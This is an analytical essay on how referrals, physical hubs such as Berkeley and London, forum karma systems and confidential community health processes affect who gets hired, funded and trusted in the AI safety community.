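Referrals seem to matter most for "generalists", who run operations, build organisations and manage research. They have fewer fellowships to apply for, and employers can't judge them by published papers. In eight interviews in 2026, mostly with senior staff of organisations that train newcomers or work on governance, four people said that personal connections were their most common way of hiring generalists, and all but one of the others implied it. Several had tried open hiring and got few applications, or candidates who didn't know the field well enough.

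Follow-up interviews that year included 18 experienced professionals who were trying to get into AI safety. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, policy and law, called it the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the interviewees had come forward after reading about the first set of interviews, so people who moved easily into the field are probably missing. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the problems people can face, but not of how common those problems are.

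One employer received 670 applications for a single job, and several complained about applicants who used AI to tailor their résumés to the advertisement. Like busy grantmakers, employers with only a minute or two for each application may favor names they recognize. Some interviewers asked which events candidates had attended, which tests whether someone already belongs to the community more than whether they can do the job. Others found it hard to interpret experience in government or consulting. An accomplished outsider can therefore look less committed than a junior insider who knows the right vocabulary.

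Some employers questioned whether that vocabulary mattered much. One had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough about the field within weeks and made the organisation much more effective. Interviewees disagreed about whether hiring this way would work for research managers, who need to understand the research itself.

Operations employers came closest to agreeing about work tests, which can show that a candidate is better or worse than their reputation. At one organisation, candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while somebody with a less obvious background excelled. But tests take up candidates' time, and a trial held in person over several days can exclude people with children, jobs or visa problems.

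The network that supplies references can also keep employers from hearing about problems in their hiring. One applicant held back criticism of an organisation because it was also acting as a reference and was in close contact with other potential employers. This is a single case, but other applicants could have the same reasons to stay quiet.

### Is hiring closed?

People from outside the field can apply for AI safety roles. MATS takes open applications, requires no previous AI safety experience and chose most of its people without a referee from the field. Barnes counted more than 300 AI safety openings on 80,000 Hours' job board in 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic invited applications for a paid residency of six weeks to six months, aimed at professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research. The residency doesn't require a background in machine learning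 and pays at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000.

An employer can advertise a job openly with a favourite already in mind, and a stranger may face a higher bar than a friend of the team. Referrals can also be fairly open. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, lets anyone suggest a candidate for its fellowships through an online form (GovAI, *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026). This helps people whose contacts aren't famous, though presumably a suggestion from someone GovAI knows carries more weight.

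Work tests are the best evidence that strangers can compete on merit, but they aren't always blind. A marker who knows the candidate's name may read an ambiguous answer more generously. MATS used a language model to score materials about applicants' backgrounds, so automated scoring didn't by itself remove the advantage of a well-known employer. A coding test marked by computer is closer to blind. MATS let 14 applicants through to mentors because of excellent coding scores, and mentors ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of everyone in the experimental track who got that far, though with only 14 people the difference could easily be luck.

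None of the hiring surveys described here counted how many jobs went to people who applied without knowing anyone, or to people from outside EA. A useful study would compare referred and unreferred candidates who scored the same on a blind test, to see how many in each group got an offer and how well those hired later did. It would also have to include unadvertised jobs, which are the most likely to go to friends. Employers could easily collect most of this data by recording how each candidate heard about the job and removing names from work tests before anyone marks them.

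## How living near Berkeley, San Francisco, London or Oxford opens doors

People who share an office or a house with AI safety staff can hear about an unadvertised job over lunch. Many of these staff work in London or in Berkeley and San Francisco, which are a short train ride apart, and some still work in Oxford. A researcher elsewhere can read the same papers but has fewer chances to meet the people who recommend, hire and fund researchers.

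### Getting into the shared offices

Constellation, in downtown Berkeley, is probably the largest shared office. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Facilities Coordinator / Facilities Specialist*, mentions five floors and 200 to 400 people a day. Even 200 people would equal 18% of the narrow count of the field in September 2025, although the field has grown since and some people in the building may be visitors or support staff. Constellation's undated advertisement, *Director of Site Services*, gives a lower figure of over 200 people a week.

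Constellation gives ongoing access to "established individuals and organizations in our network" (*Programs*). Other full-time AI safety researchers can apply to work there for three to six months. Constellation covers their travel, housing and weekday meals but pays no stipend, and it expects them in the office about three days a week (*Visiting Fellowship*). Anyone can recommend a candidate by email. An earlier call, *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation due June 13*, said the ideal applicant would already have funding. The fellowship is therefore most useful to people who have convinced one funder and want to meet others. Constellation also runs a five-month programme for people entering the field, which pays $8,400 a month (*Astra Fellowship*, on an EA job board).

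FAR Labs, also in downtown Berkeley, is much smaller. Soon after it opened in March 2023, it had about 30 members and a target of 40 to 50, according to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*. It has since reached 40. The research nonprofit FAR.AI runs it, hosts visitors free for up to four weeks and then charges enough to cover its costs. According to FAR.AI's *Programs*, the nonprofit also makes research grants with $12 million from Coefficient Giving, but for now considers only people nominated by established experts. A desk at FAR Labs might help someone meet a nominator, but it isn't essential. Of the four current grantees FAR.AI lists, one works in Berkeley and the others are in Santa Barbara, Maryland and Zurich.

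Lighthaven is easier to enter because it is mainly an event venue, and strangers can buy tickets to some of its events, such as an annual gathering for bloggers that drew over 600 people in 2025. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, owns the campus in Berkeley and rents it out. When it opened, *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* quoted roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, with lower prices for projects Lightcone considered good for the world. Lightcone says that a mortgage from Jaan Tallinn paid for part of the renovation and that the campus now nearly covers its costs. Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* reports more than 35 programmes and large events in a year, supported by about $500,000 in donations.

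Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, and outsiders generally need an employee's invitation to get past reception. Mox, a shared workspace in the city, offers two free visits a month to staff of partner organisations, including Redwood Research, MIRI and GovAI, according to *Introducing the Mox Guest Program*. Mox also fast-tracks their applications for full membership. These benefits are convenient for people who already work in the field but don't help those still looking for a job.

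The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) runs London's main shared office, which it opened in September 2023. The office has housed small organisations, such as Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact, and several training programmes. Organisations can apply for desks or private rooms, and individuals who mostly work elsewhere can become visiting members. In its *Membership overview*, LISA reserves the right to withdraw anyone's membership "in its complete discretion", including that of a single employee of a member organisation. Any shared office needs a way to remove a disruptive person. But some programmes require participants to work at LISA full-time, as *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open* specifies, so a participant who lost access to the office could also lose their place on the programme.

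Open Philanthropy recommended £640,000 over two years for LISA's London office (*London Initiative for Safe AI London Coworking Space*) and £1,268,000 for LISA in March 2025 (*London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025)). The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, among LISA's six trustees, so the London office and FAR Labs share a leader.

Oxford used to matter more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, and it employed people to think about AI risk when very few other places would. GovAI, which had started there, became independent in 2021. By the institute's account, the philosophy faculty froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. Some EA organisations still work in the city, but a young researcher now has more reason to try London or the Bay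 Area.

### What people gain by being there

Constellation serves lunch and dinner every weekday and encourages people to discuss research over them. On Constellation's website, Jaime Sevilla, who runs the research group Epoch AI, praises the conversations at lunch. Alex Mallen, a former visiting fellow, says that moving to the area and getting a job at Redwood Research within the year probably wouldn't have happened without the fellowship. Constellation chose these testimonials, so they show that a visit can lead to a job but not how often it does.

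People near a funder may also hear about money first. An anonymous analysis of grants for EA community building, written around the end of 2019, gives examples from 2018. That year, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began paying staff of local EA groups through a programme run from Oxford. Many of the first recipients appear to have attended a retreat that CEA had held in the UK for organisers of European groups. After CEA announced the winners, a well-connected person in the Bay Area asked roughly three people there, and none had known the grants existed. The same year, CEA gave about $850,000 through a separate round that took only referrals, almost 80% more than in the open round before it.

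Repeated contact also makes a person easier to judge. The fair-minded grantmaker in the earlier example turned down a stranger whose proposal looked worth 80 out of 100, because its reliability, r, was only 0.3 and her bar was 70. If she could make n independent observations, each as reliable as the proposal, the reliability of their average would be:

rₙ = n·r / (1 + (n−1)·r)

With five observations, this comes to 0.68. If they still averaged 80, her estimate would rise to just over 70, and she would fund the stranger.

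Someone who eats in the same building could provide five observations in a week without asking for a meeting. But a conversation may reveal less than a written proposal, and five conversations with a charming person may all mislead in the same way.

### Evidence from laboratories

Neighbours might collaborate because they are close, or they might have moved close in order to collaborate. In *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance*, Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) asked researchers which of the works they cited had influenced them. Being at the same institution was strongly associated with influence, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

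Catalini (2018) had a better test in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*. From 1997, asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris forced laboratories to move, often at short notice and with little say over where they went. The moves weren't strictly random, because cost and ease affected their order. But pairs of laboratories that were about to become neighbours didn't start collaborating more before the move, as they might have if they had arranged it themselves.

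Sharing a building raised the chance that two laboratories would publish together in a given year by about 1.5 percentage points, an increase of roughly 3.5 times the usual rate of 0.4%. Even so, about 98 of every 100 pairs in the same building would publish nothing together that year.

The effect came mostly from pairs of laboratories whose earlier work had little in common. Laboratories that already cited similar research didn't clearly benefit from becoming neighbours, presumably because they already knew about each other. If AI safety is similar, a shared office should help people from other fields more than insiders who read the same forums. Constellation offers short visits to experienced professionals from other industries, but it reserves ongoing access for people already in its network.

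Collaboration didn't increase until at least two years after a move. Some of that delay must be the time needed to do and publish research, but a fellowship of three to six months may be too short to have the same effect. Moving apart had no clear effect on whether laboratories collaborated, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to spend a while in Berkeley, meet people and go home.

Neighbouring laboratories also came to cite more of the same work, while separated ones came to have fewer citations in common. In AI safety, citing the same work as their neighbours could help researchers build on each other's ideas, but it could also make it harder for them to notice a shared mistake.

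Even brief meetings can help. Catalini cites an experiment in which scientists from one university attended a 90-minute information-sharing session. Those randomly assigned to the same room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. A good conference might provide some of the benefits of a hub for much less than a year's rent in Berkeley. None of this research measured whether funders favour applicants who live nearby, so it is better evidence about finding collaborators than about getting money.

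### Friends, housemates and partners

In the Bay Area, many effective altruists and rationalists live in group houses, where they share rent and meals. A housemate can mention a job before it is advertised, or tell an employer whether someone keeps promises. But when housemates also work together, someone who falls out with a colleague may have to move.

In a public discussion of Open Philanthropy in 2023, one critic argued that close ties to its staff seemed almost necessary for a technical alignment organisation to get substantial funding. The critic's examples were all in the Bay Area, and a reader pointed out that other organisations had also received large grants. Another participant, who had spent time in Berkeley, thought people moved there because everyone else was there. Those who had been around longest often ended up leading organisations or making grants. They went to the same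 parties, worked in the same offices and sometimes dated each other. This explanation doesn't require favouritism, but newcomers would still be approaching grantmakers who already had many friends with projects to fund.

The same participant considered a rule against funding organisations where a grantmaker had a personal tie. Almost everyone in these social circles received Open Philanthropy's money, so the rule would have left many of its grantmakers with nobody in their own circle to date. That may be an exaggeration, but a grantmaker whose friends are mostly grantees does risk awkwardness with them when turning down a bad project. And when those friends admit that their research is going badly, they are telling someone who may influence their next grant.

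Recusal works only if a colleague without a conflict of interest can take over. Suppose a funder has five grantmakers, and each has a close personal tie to 20% of applicants. All five would have a tie to the same applicant about once in 3,000 applications (0.2⁵) if they made their friends independently, but once in five if they all had the same friends. A funder can reduce this overlap by hiring grantmakers who live in different places. Giving budgets to outside regrantors might also help, but the participant who described Berkeley suspected that the regrantors would mostly be people who already received grants.

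### Where the money went

Other technical fields also cluster in a few cities. In 2007, ten cities had 69% of American computer science inventors. Comparable data for AI safety are scarce, but the anonymous analysis of EA community-building grants compared where the money went with where the grantmakers worked.

| Source of grants | Where it was run | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| Community Building Grants | Oxford | 89.5% of funded staff were in European groups |
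| EA Grants, first round | Mainly the Bay Area | 56% of community money went to Bay Area rationality projects and 27% to philosophy projects with Oxford ties |
| EA Meta Fund | Mostly London | About three-quarters or more went to Europe |

Just over half the money went to people or projects with close ties to Oxford, Cambridge or London. In a 2018 survey of effective altruists, 16% of respondents lived in the UK and 36% in the United States.

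The author had applied unsuccessfully for some of this money, and counted an Oxford graduate studying at Harvard as part of the Oxford network. CEA's managing director replied that CEA hadn't checked the figures and would have classified some grants differently. She also said that some of the strongest local groups were in the UK and Europe, which plausibly explains part of the pattern, but not why the one source run mainly from the Bay Area gave most of its community money there. The grantmakers probably favoured places they knew, though not necessarily on purpose. These grants are old and few were for AI safety, so they are weak evidence about what funders do now.

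### People who can't move

Visas keep some researchers away from Berkeley. In 2024, MATS let 36 fellows continue their research for four months after its main programme. About 45% worked at LISA and 11% at FAR Labs. Another 45% worked remotely, mainly for visa or personal reasons. MATS noted that visitors could do independent research in the UK for up to six months, while the United States typically limited visits to three. Constellation advises international applicants on visas, but the longer version of its fellowship wouldn't fit into a three-month visit.

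LISA had been open for less than a year but already hosted about four times as many of these fellows as FAR Labs. London is therefore a real alternative to Berkeley. The large remote group suggests that researchers don't need to be in a hub all the time once they have spent ten weeks getting to know their mentors.

People offered free housing in Berkeley may still have to pay rent on a home elsewhere, and an unpaid fellowship is hard to accept without savings or a grant. Parents may have to miss the dinners where people get to know each other, or move their family for a few months. A disabled person may be unable to travel or to work in a busy shared office. There seem to be no public figures on how many people these obstacles exclude. In a survey of 16 MATS fellows, between 30% and 50% raised concerns about visas or location, including the lack of opportunities outside the Bay Area and the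 lack of research communities in countries such as India.

Many of the newer programmes still ask people to come to an existing hub. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes a three-month residency for generalists, for which 27 people moved to Berkeley in summer 2026. LISA's *How can I make AI go well?*, an evening of short talks and organised networking, gives priority to professionals who don't yet work in AI safety, but they have to be able to get to London.

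## How forum karma and public writing build a name

A researcher who can't get to London or Berkeley can still publish work where people there will read it. Much of the field's informal writing appears on three websites that use closely related software. LessWrong began as a forum about reasoning and now carries a lot of AI safety research. The EA Forum covers effective altruism in general, and the Alignment Forum is a smaller, more selective site run by the LessWrong team. Anyone can write on the first two without a degree or a job in the field. Readers' votes add up to a score, called karma, for each post and for its author.

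### How the votes work

Users cast an ordinary vote with one click and a strong vote by holding the button down. Each vote is worth more points if the voter has more karma. jimrandomh and others set out the values for LessWrong, and EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same ones. These are some of them:

| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
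| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Suppose 20 newcomers with less than 10 karma upvote a comment, and three users with 10,000 karma each strongly downvote it. The newcomers add 20 points and the three veterans subtract 27, so the comment ends up at −7 although 20 of the 23 voters upvoted it. The newcomers can't counter this with strong upvotes, because their strong votes are also worth one point. If the veterans had cast ordinary downvotes, the score would have been 14.

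A few people can therefore outweigh many mainly by casting strong votes, and users decide how often to do so. Someone with 100 karma who strong-votes on everything has more influence than a veteran who casts only ordinary votes. One EA Forum user proposed hiding an unpopular comment only if more people had voted against it than for it, a rule that would have kept the comment in the example visible.

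A user's karma is the sum of the points on their posts and comments, so a veteran's vote, which is worth more points, also adds more to the recipient's future voting power. In principle, a faction could entrench itself by upvoting its own members. This effect is limited because voting power grows much more slowly than karma. A user with 10,000 karma has a strong vote only three times as large as that of a user with 100.

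Karma also unlocks some privileges. LessWrong users need 50 karma to moderate the comments on their own personal posts, and 2,000 to do so on posts that the site shows to everyone by default. EA Forum users need 10 karma to edit the forum's wiki. LessWrong automatically limits how often heavily downvoted people can post.

Readers can also vote on whether they agree with a comment, separately from whether they think it is worth reading. The EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum* asks people not to strong-upvote something because they agree with it, or upvote it because they like the author, but the moderators aren't sure how many users know these norms. *Will Aldred's Shortform* points out that users get downvotes and replies when they write a bad comment but no feedback when they vote badly.

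People have disagreed about the vote weighting for years. A user in LessWrong's *Vote strength* recalled that it was partly meant to stop influxes of new users from swamping the site's culture. *Revisiting the karma system*, a 2022 post on the EA Forum, argued that the most active users are probably the most committed effective altruists, so giving them bigger votes increases groupthink. Stefan Schubert replied that he wanted the gap in voting power to be larger, because he learned more from the best-informed users' opinions.

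In *Poll*, an EA Forum discussion from April 2025, the moderator Toby Tremlett said that weighted votes helped make moderation sustainable, and that he usually agreed when voters pushed a post below zero. His agreement is some evidence that the system filters out bad posts, but weaker evidence against groupthink, because he and the forum's veterans may share blind spots.

### Getting into the Alignment Forum

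The Alignment Forum relies more openly on trust. Its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, which is still posted, says the forum has about 50 to 100 members, who can publish without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Anyone else can submit a post, which appears on LessWrong while it awaits a decision. Decisions take up to three days, and rejections come with at least a sentence of explanation.

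People usually become members by writing on LessWrong until several existing members are excited about their work. Doing alignment research professionally isn't enough, even if the research is very good. An administrator once told a new member that the expected routes included having comments promoted, attending certain events, and being "someone whose name I recognize" for good alignment work.

*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes an academic's attempts to join the forum before the review queue existed. The academic had co-written a review of interpretability research that appeared on the forum and summarized 70 papers. The academic applied for membership three times without getting a reply, and could reach the team only through a personal connection. A software bug also prevented the academic from answering comments on the review.

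In the discussion under the post, an administrator apologised and explained that the team invited only people it trusted, because members were more like curators than authors. Almost all the researchers the team consulted while planning the forum had said they wouldn't take part in an open one. The academic thought it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post onto the forum. The academic accepted that the bar could be high, but wanted to know where it was and warned against looking like "an old boys' club".

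The administrator had a good reason to keep the forum selective, since busy researchers might leave if they had to sort through everything. But a stranger has to earn the members' trust almost entirely in writing, while people who already know them can earn it in other ways. Public writing can also be useful. After the academic's three private applications had achieved nothing, one critical post brought a detailed answer, a promise to fix the bug that week and the offer of a call.

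### From a post to an opportunity

A post can lead to a job or grant only if someone who hires or funds people sees it. LessWrong's moderators choose about three posts a week to email to subscribers. In January 2025 the list had more than 30,000 addresses, about 27 times the narrow count of the field later that year, and usually more than half the recipients opened the email. If the moderators choose an unknown author's post, it can reach more people in a day than the author could meet in years of conferences.

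The post then serves as a work sample. It shows which question the author thought worth asking, how they handled the evidence and, in the comments, how they responded when someone found a mistake. An employer learns little of this from a résumé. Readers may also come to feel that they know a regular author. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for his research team Dovetail, told Transformer that he had to vet "a random person from the internet", but that it was "just so much easier" with someone he already knew.

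The last step is an invitation to apply, collaborate or advise. Employers can advertise jobs on the EA Forum, within some guidelines. According to the site, people have found good applicants there before, though it gives no numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz, the four-time SFF recommender, writes a widely read newsletter about AI. SFF may have had other reasons to choose him, but anyone who wanted to know how he reasons could read hundreds of examples in his newsletter.

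Karma probably matters most at the start of this process, because a post with a high score stays near the top of the front page for longer, where more employers and funders can see it. Once they have read the post, they need the score less. For example, the formula MATS used to rank applicants for its largest track in summer 2026 had no separate term for karma, though a good post could have improved an applicant's marks for research.

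### What an early vote can do

If karma decides who gets read, it matters whether a post's score reflects its quality or its luck with the first few voters. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on a news site where users voted on each other's comments. Over five months, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Because they assigned the fake votes at random, any later difference between the groups came from the votes, not the comments' quality.

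In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) reports that a fake upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely and that final ratings were 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes did not have the opposite effect, because other users corrected them. The fake upvotes seem to have worked partly by changing people's opinions and partly by getting more people to vote, on a site where most votes were positive anyway. Taylor calls the result "path dependence", meaning that an early accident can affect the final rating.

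Unlucky posts may not recover as well elsewhere. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) reports an experiment on 93,019 posts on Reddit, a large discussion site. Researchers randomly gave each post an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and checked its score four days later. In a less skewed version of the data, the upvotes significantly raised final scores and the downvotes significantly lowered them. The effect varied between communities. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) compared eight of Reddit's busiest sections and found significant positive effects on posts in three of them and significant negative effects in two.

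These findings suggest that established authors on the EA Forum may have a head start. New posts there carry their author's own strong upvote by default, so a post by an author with 10,000 karma starts at 9 points and a newcomer's starts at 1. If early points attract more points, as they did on the news site, the established author benefits before anyone reads the post. The experiments can't show how large this benefit is, because they tested single votes on sites with different users.

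In 2012 Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and longtime LessWrong user, ran a small test on the site, described in *LW anchoring experiment*. A coin toss decided whether a second account would comment on a new post with "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a generic reason. A month later, the eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 karma and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. But one very popular post accounted for much of the gap. Without it the positive group averaged 33, and the remaining difference could easily be chance.

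The comments also got votes. Gwern estimated that the negative ones averaged about −6 and the positive ones about zero, although both were equally empty. LessWrong's users apparently tolerated thoughtless praise more than thoughtless criticism. A newcomer who wants karma may therefore find it safer to praise a post than to criticise it, unless the criticism is very good.

People don't always follow the first opinion they hear. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) studied reviewers for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The experimenters influenced whether a more positive or a more negative reviewer opened the discussion of a paper, and found no evidence that this affected which papers the conference accepted. The reviewers had already formed their own opinions and tended to move towards the average of everyone's initial scores.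 Forums might get some of the same protection from herding by hiding a post's score until the reader has voted.

### What karma rewards

LessWrong users sometimes go back to older posts and vote on which have held up best. In one such review, the correlation between a post's original karma and its later votes was 0.36, or 0.43 without one unusual post, so karma explained between 13% and 18% of the variation in the later votes. This share is probably low partly because the review covered only posts that users had already singled out as good, and good posts are harder to rank than to tell from bad ones. Karma is probably more useful for identifying posts to skip than for choosing between two promising authors.

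Karma also favours subjects with broad appeal. Suppose 1,000 people read a post about the EA movement and 10% upvote it, while 100 specialists read a technical post and half of them upvote it. If each vote is worth one point, the EA post gets 100 points and the technical post gets 50, even though the technical post's readers were five times as likely to upvote it. An analysis on the EA Forum found that posts about the community tended to get more karma than posts on niche subjects.

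Scores can also mislead authors about what a community thinks, a problem with anonymous voting that LessWrong's moderators discussed in *Banning Said Achmiz and broader thoughts on moderation* (2025). If a small group dominates the votes on a comment, an author who can't see who voted may mistake that group's opinion for the site's consensus.

Some academics object to the work itself as well as the voting. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that some of the claims people make there make established researchers think its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and feel certain. Transformer also reports frustration among researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle human language. They say newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream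 academic venues. Such work can get high karma if the voters haven't read the earlier papers either.

Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying, because researchers who write only for colleagues are less likely to hear from someone who rejects their premises.

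Defenders of the forums reply that conference peer review is slow and often not very good. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Conference reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do their reviews. A LessWrong post can get detailed criticism within hours, and anyone can read the post and the replies.

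Forums let unknown people prove themselves, but only to a particular audience. A self-taught researcher in a country with no AI safety organisations can find serious readers on LessWrong, which would be hard to do by emailing the same people. An experienced academic who doesn't know the site's vocabulary, or doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe, has to explain more to get the same reception. Both could also reach people who don't take karma seriously by publishing a paper at a conference.

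### Pseudonyms, other platforms and AI-written posts

Authors can also earn karma without giving their names. The EA Forum allows pseudonyms and several accounts per person, as long as nobody uses them to vote twice or to repeat the same opinion. It bans users from revealing who is behind a pseudonym, and prefers memorable names to throwaway accounts. This lets a pseudonym build its own reputation, as Gwern's has, but critics who open a new account to post anonymously start with no track record. To use the reputation in a job application, an author usually has to tell at least the employer who they are.

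People now also build a name outside the forums. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told Transformer that by the time a big paper reaches a conference, people have usually seen it on Twitter, now X. He thought researchers had less reason to publish at conferences if their standing depended on "how many Twitter likes you get". A post on X can reach people who never visit LessWrong, but it leaves little room to show careful reasoning. Substack writers have room for long arguments and can build an audience without winning forum votes, but they lack a forum's ready supply of critics.

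AI-written posts make all public writing harder to use as a credential. Suppose 20% of authors are strong researchers, and half of them can produce a polished, plausible post, compared with 5% of the rest. A reader of such a post can be 71% confident that its author is strong. If AI raises the share of weaker authors who can produce one from 5% to 40%, the reader can be only 24% confident.

Both forums have decided that karma alone can't solve this. The EA Forum (2026) says some AI-written posts waste readers' attention because they look worth reading but contain only a few bullet points' worth of ideas. Since July 2026 it has used Pangram, a detection program, to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. It also threatens to ban anyone who tries to build a reputation by having AI write thoughtful replies to popular posts.

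LessWrong is stricter and bars first-time writers from using any AI-written text. In 2026 it also began requiring established users to put such text in labelled blocks. LessWrong explains that readers want to know what the author believes, and that authors may not be able to defend sentences they didn't write. One commenter called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work", because the effort shows that the author cares about the subject.

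Neel Nanda objected that the policy treated very different uses of AI alike. He often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it and then edits the result, and he worried that readers would dismiss a labelled post as worthless. The moderators said his posts were fine and light editing of dictated text didn't need a label. But they didn't trust authors in general to judge this, because even some users with high karma had been getting it wrong.

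## How community health teams, private warnings and event bans enforce reputation

People usually pass on warnings about someone's conduct in private. An attendee at a conference might tell a friend that a researcher kept pressing after being told no, or an organiser might ask a counterpart in another city about a new member. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) employs a community health team to receive such warnings and sometimes act on them. The team matters to AI safety because the field overlaps heavily with effective altruism and grantmakers have asked the team about applicants.

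### What the team does with a complaint

Anyone can contact the community health team through a form, anonymously if they wish. Staff then ask what the person wants to happen. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) lets people keep identifying details even from the rest of the team, allow the accused to hear a summary of the concern, or ask staff to do nothing unless someone else complains. Staff won't go further if the person objects.

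Under the policy, staff may break a confidence if somebody is in serious danger, which they did once between 2015 and August 2024. They may also have to tell lawyers or managers about a possible crime, or about misconduct that involves their employer.

According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), its community health team may listen to the person who complains, talk to the accused about changing their behaviour, or keep the accused out of CEA events. The admissions staff for EA Global, CEA's main conference series, make their own decisions, but the community health team sometimes asks them not to admit people who have caused problems. In 2023, CEA's *Community Health & Special Projects* also mentioned telling other EA groups and organisations about known problems. The current FAQ doesn't include this among its examples, but the team may still do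 it.

Staff try to hand a case to a colleague if it involves a close friend, a housemate, a current or past partner, or someone who has funded them personally. A complaint about a person who controls the team's own funding is harder to hand over, because the whole team has the same conflict of interest. In those cases, staff ask CEA's leaders or lawyers about alternatives, such as paying for an outside opinion. An outside opinion is the more convincing safeguard, because CEA's leaders may depend on the same funder.

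### A year of cases

The Centre for Effective Altruism (2022) published anonymous summaries of the cases of interpersonal harm and similar problems that its community health team had handled in about 2021. The introduction gives the number as 19, but the list has 20 entries.

| What the team did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Barred someone from CEA events | 2 |
| Helped remove someone from a Facebook group | 1 |
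| Advised or informed a grantmaker | 3 |
| Took no action | 4 |
| Gave other advice or warnings, or talked to those involved | 10 |

One of the two people barred from events had reportedly put another community member in physical danger and sent them threats, and written messages appeared to confirm this. The other was barred from at least the next conference after several reports, and some people refused to go to events that person would attend. The person removed from the Facebook group had faced many accusations and had offered to host travellers at home.

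Two of the four cases where the team took no action began with accusations of abuse. After looking into them, staff concluded that one accuser was, if anything, more in the wrong than the accused, and that the other case involved bad relationship choices but not abuse. In the third, someone volunteered that they had behaved unpleasantly towards a former partner. The fourth was a request for help documenting the misdeeds of people outside EA, which the team didn't have the capacity to take on.

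In three of the remaining cases, the complainant's wishes limited what staff could do. In one, the complainant reported unwanted touching by a member of a local group but didn't want the member to know about the report.

The list suggests that the team doesn't ban people freely, but CEA wrote it, and outsiders can't check the summaries against the underlying evidence. Julia Wise, who wrote the account and now manages the team, said she knew some people who thought CEA was too quick to exclude others and some who thought it was too slow.

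### Excluding someone without telling them why

Wise illustrates the hardest kind of case with "Steve", a composite of several real people. Steve's former partner said he had acted in an intimidating way during an argument. Someone from an area where he used to live said several EA groups there knew him as pushy. A resident there said he had pushed to stay as a guest after he was no longer welcome. They all asked Wise not to identify them to Steve. When he applied to EA Global, Wise told him he couldn't attend CEA events because of several concerns, and that she didn't have permission to say more.

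Steve can't correct a mistake if he doesn't know what people have said about him. Wise acknowledges this, and says her understanding of a case sometimes changes a lot once she hears from the accused. One critic, commenting on her account after the Nonlinear dispute, said it was extremely unwise to take serious action against people who hadn't had a chance to hear and understand the allegations. The critic argued that courts developed due process for good reason, and that everyone in a bitter dispute fears retaliation, including false accusers and people who have misread an ambiguous situation.

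Wise's main argument for secrecy is that if she broke a confidence to act on one problem, the person who confided in her and their friends would be less willing to tell her about the next one. Staff may therefore have to choose between evidence they can't discuss and no evidence. Wise also tries to keep restrictions private so that a false accusation does less damage. This protects the accused person's reputation, but makes it harder for anyone else to notice if the team has treated that person unfairly.

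Both arguments are good, and which is stronger depends on the penalty. A secret accusation may justify keeping someone away from one conference, particularly if the alleged behaviour was violent. It is a much weaker basis for a permanent ban or for advice that could end someone's career. Staff can reduce the unfairness by asking the person who complained to approve at least a general summary for the accused, and by setting a date to review the ban. Temporary bans may also encourage honest reports, as in the models of group punishment described earlier.

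### Whisper networks and repeated reports

Most warnings spread through whisper networks, in which people privately warn each other about someone, and never reach a community health team. A person can warn a friend this way without making a formal accusation or proving anything. But newcomers, who may need the warning most, often don't know the people who could give it.

Stories also lose detail as people repeat them. In one of the 2021 cases, a grantmaking body had heard only a vague summary of reports of misconduct by someone in its field. Wise traced the story to its source and found that the original concern was less serious than the summary had suggested. With permission, she told the grantmakers what it was. The person who had raised the concern then asked her to join a call with the person it was about, and each explained their side.

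Another typical error is to count one report several times. Suppose that 5% of the people in a group have behaved in some seriously harmful way, and that a report of it is four times as likely about someone who has done it as about someone who hasn't. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds before any report are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and each independent report multiplies them by 4. After n independent reports:

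Odds = (1/19) × 4ⁿ

| Independent reports | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 2 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 3 | 64 to 19 | 77% |

Three people who each had their own bad experience would raise the probability to 77%. If all three were repeating what one person had told them, it would be only 17%. A grantmaker who calls three referees could hear the same words either way, so they would have to ask each referee how they knew to tell the difference.

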